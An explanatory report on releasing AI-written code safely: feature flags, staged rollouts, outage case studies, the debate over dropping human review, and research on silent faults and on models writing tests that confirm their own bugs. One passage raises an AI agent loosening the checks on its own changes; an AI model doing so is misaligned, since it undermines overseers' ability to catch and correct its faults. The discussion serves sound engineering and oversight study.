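Data is harder to release in stages because customers and programs constantly change it. Cloudflare plans to copy its address data into snapshots and release each snapshot in stages, stopping automatically if too many addresses disappear too quickly. The shop could similarly let the agent's database script update 100 rows, check that those customers can still pay, and only then let the script continue.

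## Feature flags and off switches

With a feature flag, the shop can install the new checkout on all 300 machines and still show it to only 1% of customers. The shop can then raise that percentage in the flag's setting to widen the release, or set it to zero to withdraw it.

### How a flag works

In pseudocode, the coding agent's change might look like this:

```
checkout(order, customer):
    if flag_is_on("new-checkout", customer):
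        return new_checkout(order)
    else:
        return old_checkout(order)

flag_is_on(name, customer):
    percent = read_setting(name), or 0 if it is unavailable
    bucket  = hash(name + customer.id) mod 100
    return bucket < percent
```

A hash function turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The "mod 100" keeps the remainder after dividing by 100, so each customer has a fixed bucket from 0 to 99. At 1%, only the customers in bucket 0 get the new checkout. At 5%, customers in buckets 0 to 4 get it, including everyone who already had it. Cloudflare's *Introducing Flagship* (2026), which announces a flag service, describes the same method.

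If the program drew a new random number for each request instead, customers would switch back and forth between versions. With the flag at 10%, a customer whose purchase takes five requests would have a 41% chance of seeing both versions of the checkout. The hash includes the flag's name so that the same 1% of customers aren't the first to get every new feature.

In Flagship, for example, a rule can select customers by country or subscription before it applies a percentage. If several rules fit a customer, Flagship uses the one with the highest priority.

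### Release flags, experiment flags and off switches

Hodgson sorts flags partly by how long they should last. A release flag hides unfinished or untried code, and a team should usually delete it within a week or two. An experiment flag divides users between versions for an A/B test. It stays for the hours or weeks needed to collect enough data, but no longer, because other changes to the system eventually spoil the comparison.

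An off switch can stay in place for years. Hodgson worked with an online retailer that could save capacity by turning off many non-essential parts of its purchasing pages just before a popular product went on sale. Google built similar switches, which its engineers named "Make-children-cry switches", for a 2011 website that tracked Santa Claus on a map. On Christmas Eve, the site raised traffic to Google's satellite-image service to 25 times its normal peak.

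The new-checkout flag is a release flag, so the shop should remove it and the old checkout code once every customer has the new version. If the checkout page also shows product recommendations, the shop might keep a permanent off switch for those. The shop would then need to keep testing the page with recommendations turned off.

### Why turning off a flag is faster and narrower than a rollback

To roll back a version, the shop has to replace the program on its machines. If it replaces a third of them at a time and each third takes five minutes, the rollback takes 15 minutes. A new flag setting can reach every machine within seconds. The difference is greater for phone apps, because without a flag the company would have to get a new version onto every user's phone.

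A rollback also removes every other change in the version. If a version contains twenty changes, including a faulty checkout change and a security fix, rolling it back reopens the security hole, while turning off the checkout flag leaves the other nineteen changes in place. This difference matters more if coding agents put more changes into each version. Google's flag systems usually let engineers run many changes in parallel and revert each one separately.

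However, the flag controls only the code behind it. While writing the new checkout, the agent might edit a shared function that rounds prices. The old and new checkouts both call that function, so a fault in it affects all customers from the moment of deployment, and turning off the flag doesn't help. Turning it off also doesn't repair any data the new checkout has already saved.

### Google Cloud, June 2025: new code without a flag

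Requests to Google's cloud services pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and hasn't exceeded a quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's full report on how this program failed.

On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks to Service Control and rolled it out region by region. The faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so the fault went undetected. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to all regions within seconds. The new code tried to read a missing value and didn't handle the error, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again all over the world.

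The new code had an off switch, which Google calls a red button, but no flag for introducing it gradually. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The switch was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and was in place everywhere by 40 minutes, when recovery began. In one large region, the restarting copies of Service Control all read from the same database at once and overloaded it, so full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. The outage also disrupted Gmail and Google Meet, and Google (2025) put its total length at three hours in a preliminary report. Ventrata warned its customers that some checkout orders and payments might not go through.

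According to Google's report, a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, before it reached customers. That depends on how the engineers would have used the flag. Google normally turns flags on for its own internal projects first. If somebody had tried the new quota checks there with a suitable policy, the program would probably have crashed harmlessly. But if the engineers had raised the flag from 0% to 100% without testing such a policy, the code would have passed every step, just as it passed the regional rollout. If the flag had been fully on by 12 June, the blank fields would then have caused the same outage.

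Even so, a flag that was still off or only partly on when the bad policy arrived would have helped Google somewhat, because most requests would have skipped the faulty code. Google has since promised to put all changes to its critical programs behind flags that are off by default.

### Knight Capital, 2012: a reused flag

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm lost over $460 million after an error that lasted 45 minutes. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

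Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, engineers moved the code that signaled Power Peg to stop. They didn't retest Power Peg, so nobody noticed that it no longer stopped when an order was complete.

In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

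The exchange's programme began on 1 August, and orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth server the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when to stop. The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or almost 19,000 per order.

Knight had deployed the code in stages, but the stages could reveal little about the new behaviour because the programme had not started. The one good warning came before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

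Knight made the emergency worse by uninstalling the new code from the seven healthy servers. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, so those servers began running Power Peg too. If Knight had first stopped setting the flag, Power Peg would presumably have stayed inactive on all eight. When a flag and a version depend on each other, engineers need to turn off the flag before rolling back the version.

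The SEC concluded that a second person checking the deployment could have prevented the disaster. Giving the flag a new name would probably also have prevented it, because the new name would not have activated Power Peg in the old program on the eighth server.

### Cloudflare, December 2025: an off switch that caused an outage

The outage of 5 December 2025 began while Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. As Cloudflare (2025) explained that day, its firewall had to examine larger requests, so engineers were gradually rolling out a bigger memory buffer. They noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size and turned it off, since they didn't need it at the time.

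The tool worked through a firewall rule that ran a further set of test rules. To disable the tool, engineers followed the written procedure and used an off switch for rules that cause problems. The switch had worked in several earlier incidents, but nobody had ever used it on a rule of this type. The program correctly skipped the rule, but then failed when a later line of code tried to read the results of the skipped rule, which did not exist. The mistake had been in the code for many years.

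The switch took effect across the network within about a minute. It harmed only customers who used both the older version of Cloudflare's software and a particular set of rules, but almost every request to their sites returned an error. After automatic alerts, engineers declared an incident three minutes after the change and reversed the change 21 minutes later.

*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage*, from the blog Surfing Complexity (2025), sums this up as "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability". Turning a feature off is also a change to the running service, and it can activate code that has run less often than the feature itself. A team can find faults in that code by regularly using its off switches on a small share of traffic when nothing is wrong.

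Cloudflare's Snapstone system can now handle control flags like this one. Releasing flag changes in steps makes an off switch safer but slower, and the delay prolongs the harm if a feature is already breaking every order. A company could keep an instant path for faults that are harming customers and use the gradual path for everything else. The testing tool would have belonged on the gradual path, because it had no effect on customers' traffic.

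### Flag combinations and old flags

Ten on-off flags allow 1,024 configurations, but a team rarely needs to test them all. Six well-chosen test runs can cover every combination of settings for every pair of flags, which is enough to trigger any fault that depends on only two. Both these tests and a canary can miss faults that depend on three or more flags.

Suppose the shop is testing three new features, each on its own random 1% of customers. About one request in a million has all three, or ten a day. If that combination always fails, it adds ten failures to the hundred or so that each 1% group produces on an ordinary day. The shop might not notice until the features reached 10% each, when 10,000 requests a day would fail. If it went straight from 1% to everyone, all orders would fail.

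Teams could limit the number of combinations by deleting flags they no longer need, but they often fall behind. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) traced flags through the history of two large open-source programs. Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, gained 603 flags in eight and a half years and lost 448. GitLab, a platform for storing and building code, gained 3,442 in five years and lost 3,038. When engineers reordered the Kubernetes list, the study counted the moved flags as removed and added again. This inflated both Kubernetes totals, so the gap between them is probably larger in proportion than they suggest.

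The typical flag lasted 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab, much longer than the week or two that Hodgson recommends for a release flag. Developers had good reasons to keep some of these flags. But the code that an old flag can turn on stays in the program as long as the flag does, and other engineers keep changing the program around it, as they did at Knight. Kubernetes developers note beside a flag's definition the version in which they plan to remove it, and some teams elsewhere require engineers to delete one flag before adding another.

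Somebody also has to decide before deployment which changes need a flag and what each flag should cover. If the agent replaces the old checkout directly, without a flag, the shop can withdraw the change only by rolling back the version or by writing and releasing another change.

### When a coding agent writes the flag

Cloudflare's Flagship announcement argues that flags could let agents release software with little human attention. An agent would write a feature behind a flag, deploy it turned off, and try it on itself or a few test users. It would then widen the release if the measurements looked good, or turn the feature off if they didn't. People would set the limits and could leave the steps to the agent. Flagship also records every flag change, so an engineer investigating a fault could see what the agent had altered.

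Cloudflare sells Flagship, and its announcement includes no results from agents working this way. The argument also depends on the agent putting all of the new behaviour behind the flag. If the agent misunderstands the checkout, it may make the same mistake in the new code, the tests and the choice of what the flag covers. It might also reuse an existing flag, as Knight's engineers did, or write a fallback that doesn't work.

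The shop can check some of this without anybody reading the code. It can send copies of real requests to the new package with the flag off, in an environment that can't charge customers, and compare its responses with the old package's. An unexplained difference suggests that the change affects the shop's behavior even when the flag is off. An automatic rule could also reject any flag name the shop has used before. Neither check shows that the new checkout works.

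The evidence on clean-up is better. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes a system at the delivery company DoorDash, which has over 56,000 flags and creates about 2,300 more each month. In May 2026, it classed 1,659 of them as stale, mainly because they were still in the code but nobody had changed their settings for 90 days. Engineers estimated that removing one by hand took an hour or two.

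For each flag, one agent looks up its live setting and proposes which behaviour to keep. An engineer confirms the choice. A second agent then removes the flag and the unused code, updates the tests and submits the change for review. The live setting matters because the default in the code can be out of date. If the new checkout is off by default in the code, but the shop has turned it on for everyone, an agent that reads only the code could delete the checkout that customers are using.

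Chandratre and Datar evaluated the system on 50 flags. Engineers accepted 31 clean-ups at the first attempt and another 14 after small revisions. In the other five, the agent removed most of the unused code but missed one or two links in a long chain of function calls, and an engineer had to finish the clean-up. The average clean-up took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79, so clearing the backlog would cost about $8,000, plus the engineers' time for confirming and reviewing.

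Chandratre and Datar observed no faults from the 50 changes, but the sample is small and covers only one company and one programming language. If 3% of clean-ups broke something, 50 in a row would still go well about one time in five, and clearing DoorDash's backlog would break something about 50 times. The results also come from a process in which engineers confirmed each setting and reviewed each change. Chandratre and Datar suggest that the system could eventually skip confirmation for simple flags that are fully on and whose default in the code matches the live setting.

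An off switch can look like a forgotten flag, because months may pass without anyone touching it. DoorDash keeps a list of flags that its system must not treat as stale, and the shop would need one too, or its agent might remove the switch for recommendations just before a busy sale. The clean-up also needs a canary and a staged rollout, because once the agent has deleted the old checkout and its flag, the shop can bring the old checkout back only by deploying code that still contains it.

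## The argument that correction after release can replace approval before it

Some engineers now think that canaries, staged rollouts and flags have made close human review of most code unnecessary. They start by arguing that review is weak. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford concluded from experience and data at Microsoft that reviews often miss functional problems serious enough to block a change (*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, 2015). *What Is Code Review For?* cites research suggesting that people can't concentrate on more than about 400 lines of code at a time. In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* (2026), Charity Majors of Honeycomb calls people "the weakest link" in validation.

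Production is also the most realistic test. In RunLLM's *The Code Nobody Read Is Already in Production*, Ben Sigelman, who helped create Google's monitoring system, predicts that engineers will come to judge whether software is correct mainly by running it in production. This does little harm if each fault reaches few users. In LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* (2026), an engineer at the company, which sells feature flags, recalls releasing a routine clean-up that contained a bug. An automatic system withdrew the change before the vast majority of users saw it.

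Invented prices for the checkout service show why this is attractive. Suppose each failed request costs the shop $2. A change that breaks every request for ten minutes then costs about $1,380 at 1% exposure and $138,000 at full exposure. Suppose also that one change in 50 is faulty, that a careful review costs $100 of an engineer's time, and that reviewers catch half the faults. The shop would spend $10,000 on review for every fault caught, to prevent about $1,380 of damage. It would do better to spend the money on monitoring and faster rollback.

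But this assumes that the canary catches every fault. If one fault in ten gets past it and costs $138,000, the average fault costs about $15,000, and review is again worth its cost, provided reviewers are as good at spotting those faults as any others. So the argument depends more on what gets past the canary, and how much damage it does, than on how often reviewers fail.

### Companies and engineers who favour it

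CloudKitchens made a cautious version of the argument in 2025. Its engineers said AI-written code had not yet lowered quality because people inspected it carefully. They expected companies to want lighter safeguards as the amount of such code grew, and suggested canaries as one. In the third quarter of 2025, the company's canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases. Human inspection had presumably missed those faults, but nobody knows how many more there would have been without inspection.

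Roblox, a gaming platform with 150 million monthly users, has gone further with a project to turn a written request into a change in production with no human involvement, which Andrew Swerdlow (2026) describes in *Prompt to Prod*. The team started with homepage experiments because it could show them to a small group of users. The process had 18 steps that needed a person, and the company lacked automatic rollback for these changes, so most of the work was ordinary engineering rather than AI.

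Roblox also dropped its rule that a person must review every change. To win over its policy staff, the team measured how often programmers adopted reviewers' suggestions. They adopted almost 70% of the AI reviewer's suggestions and 55% of those from people. This shows that programmers found the AI's suggestions useful, but not that it caught more faults. Only a small subset of Roblox's production changes currently ship without human review. Swerdlow's conditions for trying this on low-risk changes include a canary, integration tests and an agent that can roll back a change when it detects a problem.

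An OpenAI team built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Over five months, it merged about 1,500 pull requests from its agents, and human review was optional. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, explains that when agents work much faster than people can follow, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where changes arrive slowly. The product had hundreds of internal users, so a bad change could do far less harm than it could in a busy shop.

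*The Software Development Lifecycle Is Dead* (Tane, 2026) makes the boldest version of this argument, advising readers to give up code review. Tane imagines an agent that submits 500 changes a day to a team that can review about ten. Other agents would check each change, feature flags and automatic rollback would control its release, and people would step in only when the automatic checks were inconclusive. Tane calls monitoring the only stage of traditional development that survives. He is also building a product meant to free engineers from being on call.

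Majors agrees with much of the reasoning but denies telling anyone to abandon review. Some readers had taken an earlier essay that way, and Majors replied that AI calls for more engineering discipline, including better measurement in production.

### What critics think unread code costs

In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, Woodruff (2026) argues that each team can understand only a limited amount of complexity, its "complexity budget", and that every unread line uses some of it up. The harm comes when something breaks and nobody knows how the code works. Woodruff's main example is a Microsoft outage in November 2026, caused by a bug that had been in production for over three months. Rolling back a recent change couldn't help because the faulty change was so old.

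Woodruff concedes that nobody can point to an outage caused by AI-written code, and Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause of this one. The outage is good evidence that correction after release has limits, but it is also another example of review failing, because people had reviewed and tested the faulty code in the usual way.

Dex Horthy bases an objection on experience at HumanLayer, Horthy's company, which stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025. Horthy (2026) writes in *Why Software Factories Fail* that engineers eventually meet a problem an agent can't fix, however they word the request. Somebody must then understand code that nobody has read for months, while customers wait for the service to come back. In Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy recalls once advising people to read an agent's plans and skip the code, but now doubts that models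 can write good code unattended.

Horthy's explanation is that developers train coding models on tasks with quick, checkable results, such as whether a repair passes hidden tests. A badly organised program can pass every test and still cause problems months later, when a change in one place breaks something elsewhere, so training does little to discourage bad organisation. Horthy admits that existing benchmarks can't prove this, and HumanLayer sells tools for the planning and review that Horthy recommends.

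Swerdlow expects most engineers to stop understanding most of their code, and accepts that keeping a shared understanding of it "is going to be a problem". Swerdlow wants agents that can investigate production failures as well as write changes. That would answer Horthy if the agents were good enough, but the company would also be relying on them in the cases where its other safeguards had failed.

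In Conffab's *Code Review Is Not About Catching Bugs* (2026), David Poll argues that people who call review the bottleneck and people who call production monitoring the bottleneck both wrongly assume that review exists to catch bugs. Poll spent five and a half years running a council that reviewed programming interfaces at Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes Poll as saying that the most useful comments were about matters such as whether a new interface contradicted one from the previous quarter. Fowler agrees and adds that review helps team members communicate.

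Suppose the coding agent adds delivery insurance to the checkout and ticks the box by default. No requests fail, revenue rises, and the canary passes. A reviewer might still reject the change because it tricks customers into paying for something they didn't choose.

### Low-stakes decisions

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), set out a more general version of the idea that continued correction can be enough in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. In such situations, developers don't need to anticipate every difficult case. The system may behave badly for a while when something new comes up, but its developers keep retraining it on the new cases, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

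Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, at most roughly proportional to ρk√T. Here ρ is the most that one decision can matter, k is the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given one, and T is the total number of decisions. If T rises from 10,000 to a million, this limit rises only tenfold, so the permitted loss per decision falls to a tenth. The limit is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove limits of this kind for some simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

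In the shop's case, each change the coding agent submits is a decision, and gradual exposure is meant to make these decisions low-stakes by reducing ρ. With a 1% canary and a quick rollback, the worst ordinary fault costs $1,380 instead of $138,000. But this works only for harm that grows with exposure. If a single request can make the new code delete every customer's saved cards, a canary that receives 70 requests a minute could do all the damage within seconds. Swerdlow makes a related distinction at Roblox, where security came before reliability because the company knows how to recover from ordinary failures, while a security failure loses customers' trust.

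The comparison does not extend to k, because correction in Christiano's setting changes the system that makes the decisions, while a rollback restores the checkout but leaves the model that wrote the faulty change as it was. Suppose the agent submits 20 changes a day and one in 50 breaks every request. Even if the shop catches each fault at 1% exposure, the 146 faults in a year will cost it about $200,000, and it can expect the same loss the next year. Four times as many changes would cause four times the damage, whereas Christiano's limit would only double.

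Companies can partly make up for this without retraining the model. Roblox adds examples of poor changes to the tests it uses to evaluate its agents, and turns feedback into written rules for them. The OpenAI team turns bugs that users find into documentation or automatic checks. A company that takes none of these steps may find its agent submitting the same mistake again.

Christiano's argument also depends on a good way to tell better decisions from worse ones, which he expects to be the main difficulty. For the shop, that means health checks that measure what it cares about. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt the correction process quickly, so the agent shouldn't be able to loosen the checks on its own changes. Christiano warns that even then, things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Woodruff and Horthy fear a similar decline in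 a codebase that nobody reads.

### Five premises

For correction after release to replace review, five things need to be true:

1. The fault shows in a measurement. If the new checkout charges the wrong tax but every request succeeds, the error rate stays normal.
2. The fault shows at the exposure and within the time that the rollout allows. One that needs an unusual gift card or a nearly full disk may not appear in a small canary that lasts three hours.
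3. Reverting the change restores an acceptable state. paddo points out that a company can't take back an e-mail it has sent or a payment it has made, and can only try to put things right afterwards.
4. Enough AI-written changes are sound for correction to stay exceptional. If each new version contains 20 changes and 1% of changes are faulty, the shop will have to withdraw about 18% of versions. If 5% are faulty, it will have to withdraw 64%.
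5. The machinery can handle the number of changes. A service that runs three-hour canaries one after another can complete eight a day, and Tane's imaginary agent submits 500 changes.

"Exceptional" cases can still be fairly common. According to paddo, the payments company Stripe automatically rolled back 1,100 of 5,978 deployments in a year, also about 18%, while keeping its reliability above 99.999%. Stripe did not say how many of these rollbacks were false alarms.

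Whether a fault is visible, appears promptly and can be reversed depends on the particular change. The share of changes that are sound and the total number of changes depend on the agents and on how heavily the company uses them. A team could therefore satisfy all five premises at ten changes a day but not at a thousand, even if the quality of the changes stayed the same.

### Dropping review or lightening it

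Some people conclude from this argument that teams can drop human review before merge entirely. Tane comes close to this view, keeping people only for exceptions, and Horthy quotes a blunter rule from the software company StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Others draw the weaker conclusion that review can be lighter for some changes. Roblox works this way for now, as does Meta for some low-risk automated changes.

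The strong conclusion requires the premises to hold for nearly every change, including the most dangerous, because no person would read those either. It also requires that catching faults be the only benefit that justifies review. The pre-ticked insurance box makes that doubtful, since the software would be working exactly as the agent intended.

The weak conclusion requires much less, but the company has to decide before merging which changes are low-risk. That decision is a form of approval, and it can be wrong. Swerdlow finds that language models judge risk fairly well, though not always correctly. If the company received 100 changes a day, classified 80 as low-risk, and was wrong about one in 200 of those, a dangerous change would merge unread every two or three days.

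The difference between the two conclusions can also disappear when there are enough changes. Tane's team, which can read ten changes out of 500, would have to class 98% of them as low-risk. *The Final Bottleneck* describes another option, accepting fewer changes. For example, the open-source project Pi automatically closes pull requests from untrusted contributors.

How much review a team needs also depends on what it is building. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. Changes to the same service can also differ greatly in risk. The shop could reasonably let its agent reword a checkout button without human review, because a mistake would be easy to undo. It has much more reason to review a change to the code that charges customers' cards.

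## Whether a bad change shows in the measurements

Correction after release can begin only once something detects the fault. If the new checkout crashes, returns errors or takes ten seconds to respond, an ordinary health check will probably catch it. But the check may miss a fault if the service responds promptly and reports success while doing the wrong thing.

*SilentProbe* (2026), a study of such faults in services that AI agents call, describes a commercial people-search service that received two requests with badly formatted limits on company size. The service ignored the limits, returned the same count of 160,884 records both times, and reported success.

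Silent failures are common even in mature software. Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, sampled bug reports from nine widely used systems, mostly databases and other programs that store data. On average, 39% of the failures in each system were silent. The true share may be higher, because failures that go unnoticed are not reported. Of the silent failures the study examined closely, developers had given 45% one of the top two severity ratings.

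### A discount that is wrong by a cent

Suppose the shop takes 15% off every basket and rounds the discount to the nearest cent. Three candles at $2.49 cost $7.47, so the discount is $1.12 and the customer should pay $6.35. The coding agent's new checkout rounds the discount on each candle separately, from 37.35 cents to 37, so it takes off $1.11 and charges $6.36.

Every default check passes, because the new code uses no more memory or processor time than the old, nothing crashes, and the error rate stays at 0.1%, since the fault doesn't make requests fail. A longer bake time or a larger canary wouldn't help, because these measurements look normal at any exposure. If the fault affects 200,000 orders a day, the shop overcharges customers by $2,000 a day.

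The shop could add business measurements, such as completed orders, average order value and refunds. These would reveal some faults that cause no errors. For example, if a change hides the "pay" button on certain phones, fewer people buy.

A canary's average order value wouldn't reveal a fault that overcharges some orders by one cent. Suppose the 1% canary takes 20,000 orders a day, order values have a standard deviation of $30, and the fault affects one order in ten. Chance would typically move the average by about 21 cents from one day to the next, while the fault moves it by a tenth of a cent. The fault also raises revenue, so a check that looks for falling sales would record it as a tiny improvement.

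### Invariants and output comparison

An invariant is a rule that should hold for every order, however the code works. The shop could check that the price of the items, minus the discount, equals the amount charged. This would catch a discount that appears on the receipt but isn't applied to the card payment. It would miss the rounding error on the candles, because $7.47 minus $1.11 is $6.36 and the faulty order balances. To catch that error, somebody has to think of writing an invariant that states the rounding rule.

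Several research groups have tried to derive such rules from existing tests. Lou and colleagues built a tool that runs the test for an old bug on the faulty and repaired versions and infers rules from the two runs. The rules, which then run in production, detected six of seven later failures and reduced the systems' throughput by 1.27% on average. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) describes a later tool that turns ordinary tests into production checks. The tool caught 15 of 20 real silent failures that the team had reproduced.

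*FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model for the same job. Suppose a test adds one item to a list, removes it, and expects an empty list. FlyCatcher would turn this into a check that keeps its own record of every addition and removal and compares it with the real list. From 400 tests it produced 334 checks, and 300 of them were correct on tests the researchers had held back. Creating a check cost about $0.60. Running one slowed the software by up to 2.7% in the best of the four systems and 40.3% in the worst, which is a lot for a busy checkout. The checks also depend on the tests being right. If a test wrongly expects $6.36 for three candles, the resulting check would enforce that error.

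Comparing outputs needs no rule. To test a flag, the shop could run copied orders through both versions of the checkout. The difference would appear the first time somebody bought three of the candles, because one version would return $6.35 and the other $6.36.

But the comparison doesn't show which answer is right. If the shop had asked the agent to change its discounts, thousands of totals would differ for good reasons, and somebody would have to find the one-cent error among them. The comparison also can't check a new feature, which has no old version, or reveal a fault that both versions share.

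### Security holes and privacy leaks

Suppose the new checkout shows an order's confirmation page to anyone who types in the order number, without checking who they are. Honest customers open only their own orders, so they get the same responses from the old and new versions, and the totals still balance. A thief who tries other numbers sees other people's names and addresses, but the service records each theft as a successful request, so neither the flaw nor the attack may show in the measurements.

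Coding agents often write vulnerable code when nobody mentions security. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked agents to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded. Across six models, agents wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but even the best model wrote code that also resisted the attack in only 25.1%.

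The benchmark uses places where programmers had already made a security mistake, and is weighted towards difficult ones, so most ordinary changes are probably safer than these results suggest. It is still strong evidence that working code can easily be insecure. The models did best on memory errors, where the defence is usually a check next to the affected code. They did worst on information leaks, writing working and secure code in one of 144 attempts. Avoiding a leak depends on knowing who should see what, which wasn't in the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, but scores on leaks remained among the lowest.

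An unnoticed vulnerability may also lead to others. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure.

The shop can set an alarm for one visitor opening hundreds of orders, but the alarm only helps after the leak has begun, and only if somebody foresaw that kind of attack. A person or a tool has to read the code or deliberately attack it to find a hole before an attacker does, and a canary release does neither.

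### Three changes to Claude Code

Quality is harder to measure when the product is an AI system, because many requests have no single right answer. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made it look frozen. In internal tests, medium effort did slightly worse on most tasks but was much faster, so a canary that measured response time would have shown an improvement. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

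On 26 March, engineers released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working, but increasingly without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, so engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

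On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together the changes looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic eventually found the causes through specific examples from users. The postmortem doesn't say who or what wrote the code, so it isn't evidence about AI-written changes in particular.

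Anthropic promised soak periods (another name for bake time), broader tests and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less intelligent. A longer soak period gives complaints time to arrive, but it doesn't measure quality. A gradual rollout could help more if the company compared complaints from users with and without the change, since normal variation would affect both groups. Side effects might also reveal a bad change. Anthropic believes the March bug also made customers use up their allowances faster, and comparing usage per session might have caught that.

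Better code review might also have caught the bug. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty change and all the related code, it found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't.

### Faults that appear in another team's service

A change to one service sometimes causes errors only in another. Suppose the agent changes the checkout to save a 15% discount as "15" instead of "0.15". The checkout can process both formats, so its own measurements stay normal. But the refund service, which another team runs, reads the new value as 1,500% and returns an error.

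According to KL and colleagues, the most damaging regressions at Meta often cross from one service to another like this. Meta also runs the checks of related services. If the same were done here, an alarm in the refund service could stop the checkout's release.

The signal will be weaker in the refund service. All the refund machines run the same code and handle orders from both versions of the checkout, so none of them can serve as a control group. If 1% of refunds are for the canary's orders, and a tenth of those fail because they involve a discount, the refund service's overall error rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Among the canary's orders alone, it would be about 10%. The shop could measure that rate separately by labelling each order with the checkout version that produced it.

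Meta identifies related services from past correlations, so it could miss a connection that the change itself creates. The fault also has to show up in the other service's checks. If the refund service treated any discount above 100% as a free order, it would refund nothing, report success, and pass its checks.

### When one model writes the code and its checks

Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that the shop rounds the discount on each item, and writes the checkout that way. It also writes a test that expects three candles to cost $6.36, and a health check that compares the basket's discount with the sum of the item discounts. The checkout passes both, but customers pay a cent too much.

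There is direct evidence that models write weaker tests when they can see the faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written for standard programming exercises, then asked the models for tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model started afresh with only the task description. Prompting the models to reason step by step about code they could see didn't remove the disadvantage. The models were fairly small and the exercises short, so the figures may not apply to a frontier agent working on a large service.

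Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found the same problem with real bugs in Java projects. They had 11 models write tests after seeing either the faulty code or the repaired code, then ran the tests on both versions.

| Share of the models' tests that... | Shown faulty code | Shown repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| confirmed the bug | 3.84% | 0.46% |
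| found the bug | 2.98% | 8.51% |

Models that wrote more bug-finding tests when given repaired code also tended to write more bug-confirming tests when given faulty code. More capable models may therefore still have this problem, though most of the models tested were from 2025. When the models first described what the code was meant to do and then wrote tests from that description alone, they found bugs in an average of 73 of the 318 pieces of code, up from 45.

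Evidence about monitoring is thinner. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, had agents build services from 200 designs and then caused faults such as a crashed database or a wrong clock. The services' logs clearly identified only 4.95% to 13.99% of the faults, depending on the model. Some services never ran properly, but the best figure among those that did was still only 20.62%. Most services wrote plenty of log entries that didn't mention the problem. These results cover only logs, though, and a health check on errors could catch a crashed database without using logs. None of these studies had one model write a change, its tests and its health checks, so they don't show how often a single misunderstanding gets past all three.

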